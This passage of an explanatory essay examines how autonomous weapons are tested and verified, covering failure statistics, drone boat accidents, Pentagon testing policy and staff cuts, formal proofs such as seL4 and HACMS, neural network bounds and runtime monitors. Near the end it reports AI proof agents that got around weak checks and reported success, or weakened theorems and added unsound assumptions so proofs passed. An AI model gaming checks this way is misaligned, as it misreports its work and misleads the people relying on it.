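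Testers also have to notice each failure. If a drone hits the correct truck after tracking the wrong one for half the flight, a tester who records only hits and misses will log a success.

### Very low failure rates

Two papers in 1993 showed that this kind of testing quickly becomes impractical. In one, NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined software whose failure could kill people, such as airliner flight controls, where the usual target was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule above, showing this takes about three billion failure-free hours, which is 342,000 years on one computer or 342 years on a thousand running in parallel.

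Engineers had hoped to avoid the problem by running several independently written programs and comparing their outputs. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million runs. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that engineers can't assume independence, since programmers may make the same mistakes on hard cases. Checking that both programs fail together so rarely would take about three million runs, which is the testing the second program was meant to avoid.

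Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, approached the question from the other direction and asked what a clean record predicts. For an observer who starts with no view about the failure rate, the chance that a program which has run for *t* hours without failing will run for another *s* hours is roughly

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

If *s* equals *t*, the chance is one half. By the same reasoning, a weapon with 3,000 clean runs has about an even chance of completing the next 3,000 without failure. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that other evidence, such as a careful development process or a good record with similar products, could justify somewhat more confidence, but not nearly enough to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

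Attack drones need a very low failure rate because armies now use them in enormous numbers, even though each drone doesn't have to work for a billion hours. If an army launches 100,000 autonomous drones a year and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking the wrong target, it can expect about 100 wrong attacks a year. Reducing that to one a year requires a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 test runs without a wrong attack to demonstrate.

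Self-driving cars are the nearest civilian comparison. American drivers kill roughly one person per 100 million miles, so a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars do better. A large fleet can cover that distance on the same roads its customers use. A weapons company cannot run an equivalent test, because its robots are meant to operate in war. Enemies may also disguise themselves to fool the robots, which other road users rarely do to self-driving cars.

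In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, the engineer Missy Cummings (2026) expects AI weapons to share the reliability problems of self-driving cars. These include poor handling of uncertainty and latent failure modes, which are faults that stay hidden until an unusual situation triggers them. The cars' record shows that real-world testing is essential for finding such faults, and Cummings warns that relying on simulation alone for weapons could lead to catastrophic oversights. She favours strict testing on physical ranges built for AI over an outright ban on AI in weapons, but considers generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, highly unsuitable for weapons.

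### Simulation, laboratory rigs and field trials

Simulation is the obvious way to get large numbers of runs. The weapon's software runs inside a model of the world that generates its sensor inputs, so testers can fly thousands of missions overnight without endangering anyone. They can also stage events too dangerous for a test range, such as a child running towards the target.

A simulator contains only what its designers put in. A million simulated runs without a failure rule out a failure rate above three in a million, but only in the simulated world. If 1 percent of real missions involve something the simulator leaves out, and the weapon fails in half of those, its real failure rate is at least 1 in 200.

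Building a trustworthy simulator can also take years. Schmidt and Guertin (2026), both former directors of the Pentagon's independent test office, describe the F-35 fighter's simulator in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*. The programme underestimated how complex the job was, abandoned its first attempt and started again. The second attempt produced what Schmidt and Guertin call a gold standard, but it came into use only after the manufacturer had built more than 1,000 aircraft, so the faults it helped to reveal were more expensive to fix.

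Hardware-in-the-loop testing is more realistic than pure simulation because engineers connect the weapon's actual computer, and sometimes its sensors and motors, to a simulator that feeds them artificial signals. This can expose faults that a pure simulation misses, such as a processor that falls behind when too many objects appear at once, or two components that use different units. Leaving the rig on for a week costs little, and might have exposed the clock error at Dhahran, which short tests missed. But a screen in front of a thermal camera doesn't reproduce the heat a tank gives off, and tests on a laboratory bench leave out vibration, such as that of a speedboat.

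Field trials usually proceed in stages. A drone might first fly without a warhead over an empty range, with a safety pilot ready to take over, then against moving targets, then under jamming and finally with live explosives. In the American system, developmental tests check whether a weapon works as its engineers intended, and operational tests check whether ordinary soldiers can use it in realistic conditions. Field trials catch problems with weather, radio links and handling that laboratory tests miss.

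Field trials can miss rare events because they include too few runs. They also leave out much of what makes distinction hard. Test ranges have no residents, and the soldiers playing the enemy often follow a script. Testers can't put civilians in front of a live weapon, but they could fly an unarmed drone over volunteers who act out surrender and other hard cases.

Schmidt and Guertin are most worried about faults in the connections between systems. Separate services and companies build equipment that has to work together, but organisers often cut large joint exercises to save time or money. They say troops have discovered only in the field that a drone could not link to a Navy ship, or that an AI guidance system failed under jamming.

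Regression testing means repeating old tests after a change to check that the update hasn't broken anything. It is good at catching known faults that return, but it can't find a fault for which nobody has written a test. With neural networks, the number of errors can also stay the same while the errors themselves change. If the old version misclassified 50 of 1,000 test pictures and the retrained version also misclassifies 50, the accuracy is still 95 percent, but 40 of the mistakes may be new, and some may be misclassified school buses. Testers therefore have to compare the two versions picture by picture.

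Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, added that a weapon which keeps learning in the field needs regular regression tests, even if nobody updates it, and predictions of how its behaviour might change. The paper, written at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the Pentagon, lists ten such challenges. One is that testers need access to the software's internal states to tell a mistake in recognition from a bad decision that followed correct recognition, because the two need different remedies.

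Another challenge is safety during the tests. Haugh and colleagues noted that testers had traditionally relied on the training and common sense of equipment operators. An uncrewed machine has nobody on board to notice that something is about to go wrong.

### Two accidents with drone boats

At 3:28 p.m. on June 23, 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed Navy speedboat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the speedboat's engine started. The speedboat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

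Accounts of the cause differ. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson as saying that a preliminary investigation pointed to an "inadvertent command" that turned the engine on. The Navy didn't answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical malfunction. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) says a human participant sent the command, but cites no evidence beyond the Navy's words.

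In a Reuters report carried by TRT World, an anonymous person with direct knowledge said that this accident and another a few weeks later both resulted from software failures and human error. These included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external software that steered them.

These accounts can both be true. Someone may have pressed the wrong button, and the software may then have passed on a command it should have blocked. Or the external software may have sent the command itself because it had lost track of the boat's state. In either case, nothing stopped an engine from starting while the boat was under tow. A person on board would probably have refused to start it. For software to block the command, a designer has to anticipate towing, give the software a way to detect it, and make sure every program that can start the engine receives that information.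 The simplest protection may be a switch for cutting the starter circuit before anyone attaches a rope. The Navy said it was adding safety procedures but didn't describe them.

The other accident happened in July, during a Navy test meant to show off the Pentagon's best drone boats. A boat made by the American company Saronic stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a boat made by its rival BlackSea Technologies hit it from the right. The video shows the BlackSea boat strike a wave, rise out of the water, ride over the Saronic boat's foredeck and apparently keep going.

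Nobody has published an explanation of why the moving boat did not avoid the stationary one. Its sensors may have missed a low grey hull among the waves. The software may have detected the hull but predicted that it would move away, as a working boat would have done. Or the moving boat may have been following a route based on reported positions, which the stalled boat had stopped sending. Each fault would need a different repair, which is the diagnostic problem that Haugh and colleagues described. Tests of a single boat could have missed all three.

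After the July collision, the Pentagon unit that had bought technology for the tests paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. L3Harris supplied control software for some of the boats. The unit gave no public reason for the pause, and L3Harris said it stood behind its product's safety.

Neither accident killed anyone, and trials exist partly so that accidents like these happen before a war. But BlackSea was already building dozens of its boats a month, so a fault found in a trial could already be present in a hundred finished boats. The Navy also hasn't published the number of test runs. Two accidents in 50 runs would be much more alarming than two in 5,000. Even with 5,000 runs, the testers could not claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 run in 1,000 ends in an accident. With two accidents, they would need about 6,300 runs to make that claim.

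### Anduril's test record

Anduril, a large American maker of autonomous weapons, has had several public failures, which Chomsky summarises in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. One of its Altius drones fell 2.4 kilometres over Eglin, an air base in Florida, and another spiralled and crashed. In January 2025, a Ghost X, a small uncrewed helicopter, spun and fell during Army training in Germany. At another event, a software fault left several uncrewed boats unable to continue, and other vessels had to tow them to shore.

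The company replied that finding faults is the purpose of testing. "We do fail … a lot," it said, and argued that critics had picked out a handful of incidents from the thousands of tests its engineers run each year. In one Altius trial, a routine check at another site showed that a software problem made the launch tube recoil dangerously. The team stopped, found the fault and fixed it, and the drone flew two days later.

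This is a reasonable defence of failing in tests, since a company whose prototypes never fail may be testing them too gently. But one successful flight is weak evidence that a repair worked. If the fault occurred in one launch in ten, the next launch would have had a 90% chance of going well without any repair. A convincing test would recreate the conditions that caused the recoil and repeat the launch many times.

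Anduril also cites Ghost X's wider record, including nearly 400 flights with one Army brigade and more than 1,200 hours across 13 units. If none of those 400 flights had failed, the brigade could be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below about 0.75 percent per flight. But Anduril doesn't say how many failed, so the totals can't establish how reliable the helicopter was. The "thousands of tests" have the same limitation.

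Some faults appeared only in combat. Chomsky reports Anduril's account that Altius and Ghost struggled in Ukraine early in the war, when heavy jamming left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15 percent. Anduril redesigned Ghost in response and says the new version met performance standards in Ukraine and in US government electronic warfare tests. This supports the company's case for learning quickly from the field, but it also suggests that the earlier tests did not include enough jamming.

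### What American rules require

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, and realistic tests against opponents who adapt. If a weapon changes after completing its first operational tests, the Pentagon has to test it again to make sure the changes haven't degraded critical safety features.

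Senior officials must also review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Last-mile autonomy is exempt because a person still selects the target. The exemption also covers supervised weapons, such as Phalanx, that defend ships or bases against objects such as missiles. The deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need, but the separate section on testing contains no such waiver.

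The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It calls for "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as intended, and defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission. It leaves officials to set minimum reliability thresholds elsewhere. A single number for every weapon would make little sense, since a higher failure rate is acceptable for a gun that shoots at missiles over the open sea than for a drone over a town. But without a published number for each weapon, outsiders can't calculate how many test runs would have been enough.

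On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that compressed testing. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for a limited update of the definitions, which determine which weapons get a senior review. The 90 days ended on September 3, but no updated version appears to have become public by early December.

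The Department of Defense's non-binding *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, published in September 2025, gives more detailed advice. It says that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too vague, inconsistent or impossible to test. A requirement to "avoid civilians", for instance, can't be tested until someone specifies the distances, the conditions and an acceptable error rate. The guidebook also warns that nobody knows how AI components will perform in situations that testers haven't tried, and notes that removing the human operator shifts responsibility for safety onto designers, developers and testers. Its recommendations include continuous testing, deliberate attempts to deceive the system, and keeping critical code separate from the rest so that a change to one part is less likely to affect the other.

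### Fewer people to check the tests

The armed services run most of their own operational tests. An independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, approves the test plans for major weapons and reports the results to Congress. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to its staff. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), he said the office had redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons.

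GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the effects. The office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June, and 45 by January 2026. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) puts the starting number at 126, which may reflect a different way of counting. The office also cut the number of programmes it oversees from 265 to 173. It had about three programmes for each civilian post before the cuts and nearly four in January, and some of those posts are administrative.

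Staff told the auditors that they had to take on more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know well. They thought this made it more likely that weapons with undocumented shortcomings would reach soldiers. GAO also reports that a halt to a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The staff had just seen colleagues lose their jobs, which may have affected their views, but the workload figures are consistent with their account.

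Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) were less alarmed. They thought the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety, since the services would go on testing. But William LaPlante, who used to run the Pentagon's weapons buying, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that a second opinion matters because the people who build or manage a weapon may not tell you whether you tested it properly.

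The statistics support LaPlante on one point. A test plan determines which conditions count, what qualifies as a failure and when testing stops. A programme under pressure to deliver has an interest in all three, and can, for example, reach 3,000 runs without a failure by choosing easy conditions.

Many autonomous systems may receive no independent oversight. By February 2026, the test office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 efforts in a buying process designed for rapid prototyping and fielding. Outsiders can also check less, because all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31, according to the letter from the Office of Senator Warren.

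### AI-written code and a proposed law

Pentagon rules that took effect on September 8, 2026 treat AI-generated code as unverified input, according to MeriTalk. The code must go through review and security testing as rigorous as that for code written by hand, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety. Developers remain responsible for the result, and teams must record which models they used.

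The rules also cover tests written by AI. This matters because a model that gets a requirement wrong can produce faulty code and a test with the same error, so the code passes. Human approval helps only if the reviewer has time to think, and a reviewer approving 200 changes in a day has little more than two minutes for each.

The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), a bill proposed in Congress, would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law. The Pentagon's research chief would have to verify each covered weapon before prototyping and again before fielding. Each verification would last three years and also cover substantially similar variants. Three years is a long time for software that changes every few weeks, though the bill would also require new tests after changes. Which variants need their own verification would depend on how officials interpret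 "substantially similar". Supervised weapons that defend against incoming attacks would be exempt, as they are from today's senior reviews.

The bill would make the independent test office responsible for ensuring that every covered system works against adaptive enemies, whichever buying process it came through. That would formally close the fast-track gap, but 45 civilians seem unlikely to be able to do the work.

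The Senate Armed Services Committee put most of this text into its draft of the annual defence bill in June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft also creates a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could show how often IFF fails without causing an accident, but only if it also includes the number of uneventful flights. According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), Congress had not passed a final version of the bill by mid-November.

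### How much testing is enough in a war

The case for fielding weapons quickly is that delay also kills people. An army that spends 300 days testing a drone against one kind of jammer may finish after the enemy has replaced that jammer. The corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran a day too late. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that when Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare on September 30, he said war was changing faster than the process to support it.

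Two days earlier, Hegseth had signed a memo on weapons that shoot down drones. Under the memo, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Approvers should grant interim permission when tests indicate a low or manageable risk.

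These rules are sensible if the services can recognise a material change, which can be difficult with software. Changing a few lines of code can alter how a weapon behaves, and a weapon may meet a new kind of target even if its code hasn't changed. Relying on another service's results also saves time, but desert results are weak evidence of how a weapon will perform in a port.

Those who want more testing mostly accept the need for speed. Schmidt and Guertin praise a drone programme that awarded contracts in as little as 110 days, compared with 12 to 18 months under older processes. But they object that the Pentagon sped up buying without speeding up testing to match, and cut experienced testers before automated tools were ready to replace them. They want better simulators and more automated testing, with independent people still in charge.

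Anduril argues that an 85 percent solution today is better than a perfect one that arrives too late. The strength of that argument depends on what happens in the other 15 percent. A drone's owners lose some money and perhaps an opportunity if it misses and lands in a field, but if it attacks the wrong people, it harms people who had no say in the decision to deploy it early. The argument for speed is therefore much stronger for a weapon that shoots at drones over an empty field than for one that looks for people in a village.

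A short test can also rule out the worst weapons. At ten runs a day, 60 clean runs take six days and rule out a failure rate of 1 in 20. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes most of a year. An army in a hurry could run the short test, field the weapon only where mistakes would do little harm, and keep counting runs and failures before using it anywhere else. But no practical number of runs will demonstrate a failure rate as low as 1 in 100,000 in software that changes every two weeks, so some engineers try to prove parts of the software correct instead.

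## Mathematical proof and runtime monitoring

A proof can cover every case at once, which no number of test runs can do. Tests "can never tell you what the system will never do", as Kathleen Fisher of DARPA puts it in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*. Formal verification is mathematical proof that software satisfies a stated property in every case the model covers. A useful property for an armed drone is "no weapon release outside the permitted area or without a valid authorisation". In logical notation:

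release → (inside ∧ authorised)

Engineers can check this rule by static analysis, model checking or theorem proving.

### Checking one rule

In static analysis, software examines a program's text without running it. An analyser can trace every route through the code to the instruction that releases the weapon, and report any route that skips a check. Suppose a programmer adds a routine that resumes the mission after the computer restarts, and the routine jumps straight to the release step. Testers who never restart the drone in flight would miss the error, but the analyser would report it. It might also report routes that no real flight could take. Fast analysers usually prove only simple properties. Facebook's Infer checks a change to the company's code in under ten minutes, according to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), but it proves only that the code is free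 of two common kinds of programming error.

A model checker searches through every state that a simplified model of the program can reach. Suppose the drone is inside or outside the area, has authorisation or doesn't, and has a weapon that is safe, armed or released. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 states. The program checks the area and the authorisation when it arms the weapon, then releases it a little later. The model checker starts with the drone outside, unauthorised and safe. It lists every state that one event can lead to, then every state that two events can lead to, and so on. In the fifth round it finds a violation and prints the events that led there:

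| Event | Position | Authorisation | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Outside | No | Safe |
| Drone enters the area | Inside | No | Safe |
| Commander authorises the attack | Inside | Yes | Safe |
| Program checks both conditions and arms | Inside | Yes | Armed |
| Wind pushes the drone out | Outside | Yes | Armed |
| Program releases the weapon | Outside | Yes | Released |

The same round reveals another violation, in which the commander cancels the authorisation after the program has armed the weapon. The programmer fixes both violations by repeating the checks at the moment of release. The model checker then searches until no event leads to a new state. It finds only nine reachable states, and because none of them breaks the rule, the search proves that this model always obeys it.

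The model assumes that the final check and the release happen at the same instant. If the position reading is a tenth of a second old, a drone flying at 80 kilometres an hour has moved 2.2 metres since it was taken. The programmed boundary therefore has to be inside the permitted one by at least that distance plus the navigation error.

Real programs have far more states. Adding 30 yes-or-no variables to the 12-state model would produce up to 13 billion. To avoid listing states one by one, many model checkers turn the question into a huge logical formula and pass it to a program called a solver. Solvers have become much faster. Fisher and colleagues describe a comparison on the same computer, in which the best solver from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems and the best from 2011 took 40 seconds.

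Theorem proving can handle an unlimited number of states. Someone proves that the rule holds when the drone powers on and that every step the program can take preserves it. The proof uses symbols instead of particular coordinates, so it covers every position and any shape of area. A small, well-tested program checks each line of the proof. Haugh and colleagues give a similar provable rule, that a weapon cannot fire while its turret is rotating.

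Both rules are safety properties, which forbid bad events, so a weapon that never fires satisfies them. The requirement that the drone eventually act on a valid order is a different kind of property, called liveness.

### Proved variables and real objects

The proof is about variables in the computer's memory. "Inside" means that the navigation software places the drone inside the area, and counterfeit satellite signals can make it do so when the drone is outside. "Authorised" means that a message arrived with a valid cryptographic signature, which an enemy with a stolen key can produce.

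The army could add a third condition, that the target must be a tank. The model checker would treat the classifier's label as another input and try both "tank" and "not a tank" without examining any pictures. It could prove that the weapon never releases unless the label is "tank", but this theorem would still be true if the classifier labeled a bus "tank" and the weapon destroyed the bus.

Proving that a classifier's label is correct would require a mathematical definition of which pictures show tanks, and nobody has one. Even a weapon whose classifier has exact written rules can pass a proof that it follows them and still attack the wrong object. The Patriot computer that misclassified the Tornado applied its rules as written, so such a proof would have succeeded.

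Such proofs still let engineers rule out whole classes of coding fault and concentrate their tests on sensors, rules and equipment. They also require engineers to write down their assumptions, which gives testers a list of things to check.

### The seL4 kernel

In 2009, Australian researchers proved that the C code of seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines, does only what its written specification allows. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs can use which parts of the memory and hardware. The researchers later proved that a correctly configured seL4 stops a program from changing data it has no permission to change. For some processors, the proof extends to the compiled machine code, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

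Fisher and colleagues report that the kernel took two person-years to design and write and 11 to prove correct, plus nine spent on better proof tools. The proof ran to about 480,000 lines, or 48 for each line of code. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* gives the time as twenty years, but the figure is about 20 person-years, shared by a team.

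seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proof takes for granted. This includes about 340 lines of low-level assembly code on ARM processors, some 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and hardware that works as the model predicts. Devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The proof that programs can't leak secrets to each other leaves out timing channels, through which one program learns something from how long another takes.

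### Attacks on a quadcopter and a helicopter

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012, tested whether such proofs could protect real aircraft. Professional hackers first attacked the unmodified aircraft. They connected to a commercial quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. They also broke into Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot, and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

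Researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, producing about 80,000 lines in languages that rule out many common errors. They proved that attackers could not exploit memory errors such as buffer overflows, in which data spills into memory reserved for something else. They also proved that the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials, and would eventually deliver every valid message it received to the motor controller. The hackers had the source code and six weeks, but could not break in by radio.

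For the next test, the quadcopter's mission computer ran seL4, which kept the security-critical software in one partition and an ordinary Linux system with camera software in another. The hackers started with full administrator rights in the Linux partition. They destroyed the camera software during a flight, but they could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight controls. The isolation between partitions also held on the helicopter.

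In February 2017, the helicopter flew itself around hills near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer in flight. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter stayed on course and the pilot never touched the controls.

Darren Cofer, who worked on HACMS at the aerospace company Rockwell Collins, said in Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) that the team had proofs that its systems had no vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit. That goes too far. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the tools gave no overall proof of system security, and that the link between the kernel's theorems and the security of the whole aircraft was informal.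 The programme also assumed correct hardware, and the proofs did not cover jamming. The hackers' failure in a test is good evidence that the defences were strong, but it does not prove that the systems had no exploitable vulnerabilities.

HACMS also protected the flight controls by confining the camera software to a separate partition and treating it as expendable. An attacker who took over that partition could do no worse than send false data to the mission software. On a surveillance helicopter this might spoil some pictures, but an autonomous weapon uses the same kind of data to choose its target. The weapon would fly towards whatever the attacker had labelled a tank, even though the partition had protected its flight controls.

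### From HACMS to current weapons

Proof is moving slowly into military products. In June 2025, the US Air Force announced that it would use formal methods on the software of the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone. Engineers plan to run the new tools on old versions of the code to show that the tools find flaws that conventional testing missed. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* gives each project about 24 months, so results may not come until mid-2027.

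*Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes how Collins Aerospace ran its drone autonomy software unmodified on seL4. In a simulation that included the real computer hardware, the software completed a surveillance mission with several drones. Two of its applications had to run elsewhere because they did not fit on one processor core. The seL4 kernel can keep a fault in the autonomy software from spreading, but nobody had proved that the autonomy software makes good decisions.

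Abstracts for the seL4 project's annual summit (seL4, 2026) describe work on a small throwable robot and on the software of US Army ground vehicles. In one, Anjana Rajan, a former White House official, warns that a system can be unpredictable even when each component behaves exactly as proved. The crew of the Gettysburg had a similar problem when their IFF and data link failed to pass on information that other equipment had.

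### Proofs written by AI

The labour behind seL4 discouraged most developers from attempting anything similar, but AI has since reduced it. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small language model proposes the next step of a proof. A proof checker tries the step, while other tools repair failed steps and discard false goals. The system proved up to 77.6 percent of the seL4 theorems in a benchmark. An earlier system had proved 88 of 1,077, or about 8 percent. People had already written the theorems, so these figures measure only how well the systems find proofs.

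*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex outperformed systems with purpose-built proof strategies.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel used in teaching. The work took 102 days and covered 6,657 lines of code, including the start-up and assembly code that seL4's proof assumes to be correct. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of code, but a proof checker checked it, so nobody had to read it all. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the standard mathematical model of the processor, which shows that a proof can rest on a faulty description of the hardware. The theorems do not cover liveness or leaks between programs.

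In November 2026, Google DeepMind proved that the compiled encryption code in the messaging app Signal matches its specification. Tom's Hardware reports that AI agents wrote 5.3 million lines of proof about the machine instructions and flagged about 1 percent of the codebase for people to review.

In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote and verified security software, with a proof tool checking 49,280 conditions. Supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less effort than comparable verification by hand. But for much of the software, the tool proved only that the code would not crash with certain errors, and some defects emerged only in ordinary tests or human review of the specifications. When the checks were weak, an agent tried to get around them and reported success.

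*AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) found that agents tend to weaken the theorem or add an unsound assumption if that lets the proof pass. For the release rule, an agent could assume that the drone is always inside the permitted area. The proof checker would accept the proof, but the proof would be worthless. A person therefore has to read the theorem and its assumptions, which are much shorter than the proof.

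Proofs that take less work could matter a great deal for drones that get new software every two weeks. Haugh and colleagues warned in 2018 that any change to verified software could invalidate its proof. If agents can repair the proof within days, an army could require a new proof with every update. However, someone still has to write the specification, and Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, points out that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong in use.

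### Bounds on a neural network

A neural network has no readable rules, but it is a long series of arithmetic operations, so engineers can calculate limits on its output. A network with one neuron might compute

output = ReLU(2*a* − *b*) − 1

where *a* and *b* are the brightness of two pixels, and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a positive output means "target" and a negative one means "not a target". When *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.2, the output is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the network reports no target.

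Now let each pixel change by up to 0.02. The output is highest when *a* rises to 0.52 and *b* falls to 0.18, and lowest when they move the other way:

| Permitted change in each pixel | Lowest output | Highest output | Sign certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.26 | −0.14 | Yes |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.1 | No |

If each pixel changes by at most 0.02, the output is always negative, so no combination of changes can produce the label "target", but some combinations can if the limit is 0.1. A change of *e* in each pixel can raise the output by 3*e*, so the label is certain only if *e* is less than 0.2 / 3, or about 0.067.

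Larger networks are harder to verify because simple bounds become too wide. Suppose two neurons always produce the same value, between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but a tool that handles each neuron separately can only bound the result between −1 and 1. If such a tool fails to certify a label, the network may still be reliable.

Exact methods avoid this by treating separately the cases where each ReLU's input is positive or negative. A network with 300 neurons could have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these cases, or about 10⁹⁰. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues found ways to skip most of them and proved properties of networks of this size. The networks advise uncrewed aircraft on how to avoid collisions, and each had only five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft.

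Proof tools have since been able to handle image classifiers with millions of weights, and in a few cases more than 100 million, though usually only for very small changes to the picture. YOLO11n, the detector from the search experiments, has about 2.6 million weights, so its size alone may not prevent verification. But a 640-by-640-pixel colour picture gives it more than 1.2 million inputs, and it has to find objects as well as label them.

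A bigger problem is that most certificates cover small, separate changes to each pixel, often a few brightness levels out of 255. Smoke changes a picture much more. If 30 percent of the light in a pixel comes from smoke with a brightness of 200, a dark pixel of 40 becomes

0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 200 = 88

That is a change of 48 levels. Engineers can't permit every pixel to change by up to 48, though. If a soldier is 90 levels darker than the background, raising the soldier by 45 and lowering the background by 45 makes the two identical. No detector could find a person in that blank picture, so a certificate would be impossible.

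A more realistic method is to vary the amount of smoke from none to 30 percent and calculate how the output changes. The tool then varies one number instead of a million. But real smoke is uneven and drifts, so the certificate would cover only smoke that behaves as the formula describes. A new enemy uniform is harder to express in a formula because it could have any colour or pattern.

A certificate also shows only that a label is stable, not that it is correct. If a network mistakes a particular bus for a tank, engineers might be able to prove that it will still do so when each pixel changes slightly.

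### Backups that take over near a limit

Since nobody can prove that the classifier is right, engineers can surround it with simpler software that they can check. A runtime monitor watches a complex component in operation and overrides it when a limit is reached, usually by switching to a trusted backup. The monitor has to act early enough for the backup to work.

The US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014, a successful example of runtime monitoring. The system repeatedly calculates the path the jet would follow if it began to recover immediately, and compares this path with a stored terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the jet upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.

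Suppose the jet is diving at an angle of 30 degrees and a speed of 200 metres a second. About one of the five units of force offsets gravity, which leaves roughly four to bend the path upwards. The jet then follows a curve with a radius of

200² / (4 × 9.8) ≈ 1,020 metres

and loses 1,020 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 137 metres, before it flies level. If it takes a second to roll upright first, it loses another 100 metres. The system therefore has to act at least 237 metres above the ground, plus a margin for errors in the map and the jet's position. If the margin is too large, the system will interrupt pilots who are flying low on purpose, and they may switch it off.

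The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016, it pulled a jet out of a dive after a trainee passed out in a hard turn. It works well because a computer can measure the jet's height and speed, the ground hardly changes, and climbing is nearly always safe.

The X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, uses a similar arrangement to test AI pilots. If experimental software exceeds set limits, control returns to the normal flight system, and the human pilots on board can also switch the software off. From December 2022 to September 2023, DARPA and the Air Force made 21 test flights with AI pilots and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In mock dogfights, the X-62A came within 2,000 feet of a crewed F-16 at 1,200 miles an hour. DARPA reported that the human pilots never had to switch the AI off during these dogfights.

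Twenty-one flights without a problem would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate was no higher than 13 percent per flight. The case for letting the AI fly therefore depended heavily on the limits and the human pilots. If 1,200 miles an hour was the jets' closing speed, they would have covered 2,000 feet in just over a second, which leaves a human little time to react. Neither jet fired live weapons, so the flights tested manoeuvring and not the choice of lawful targets.

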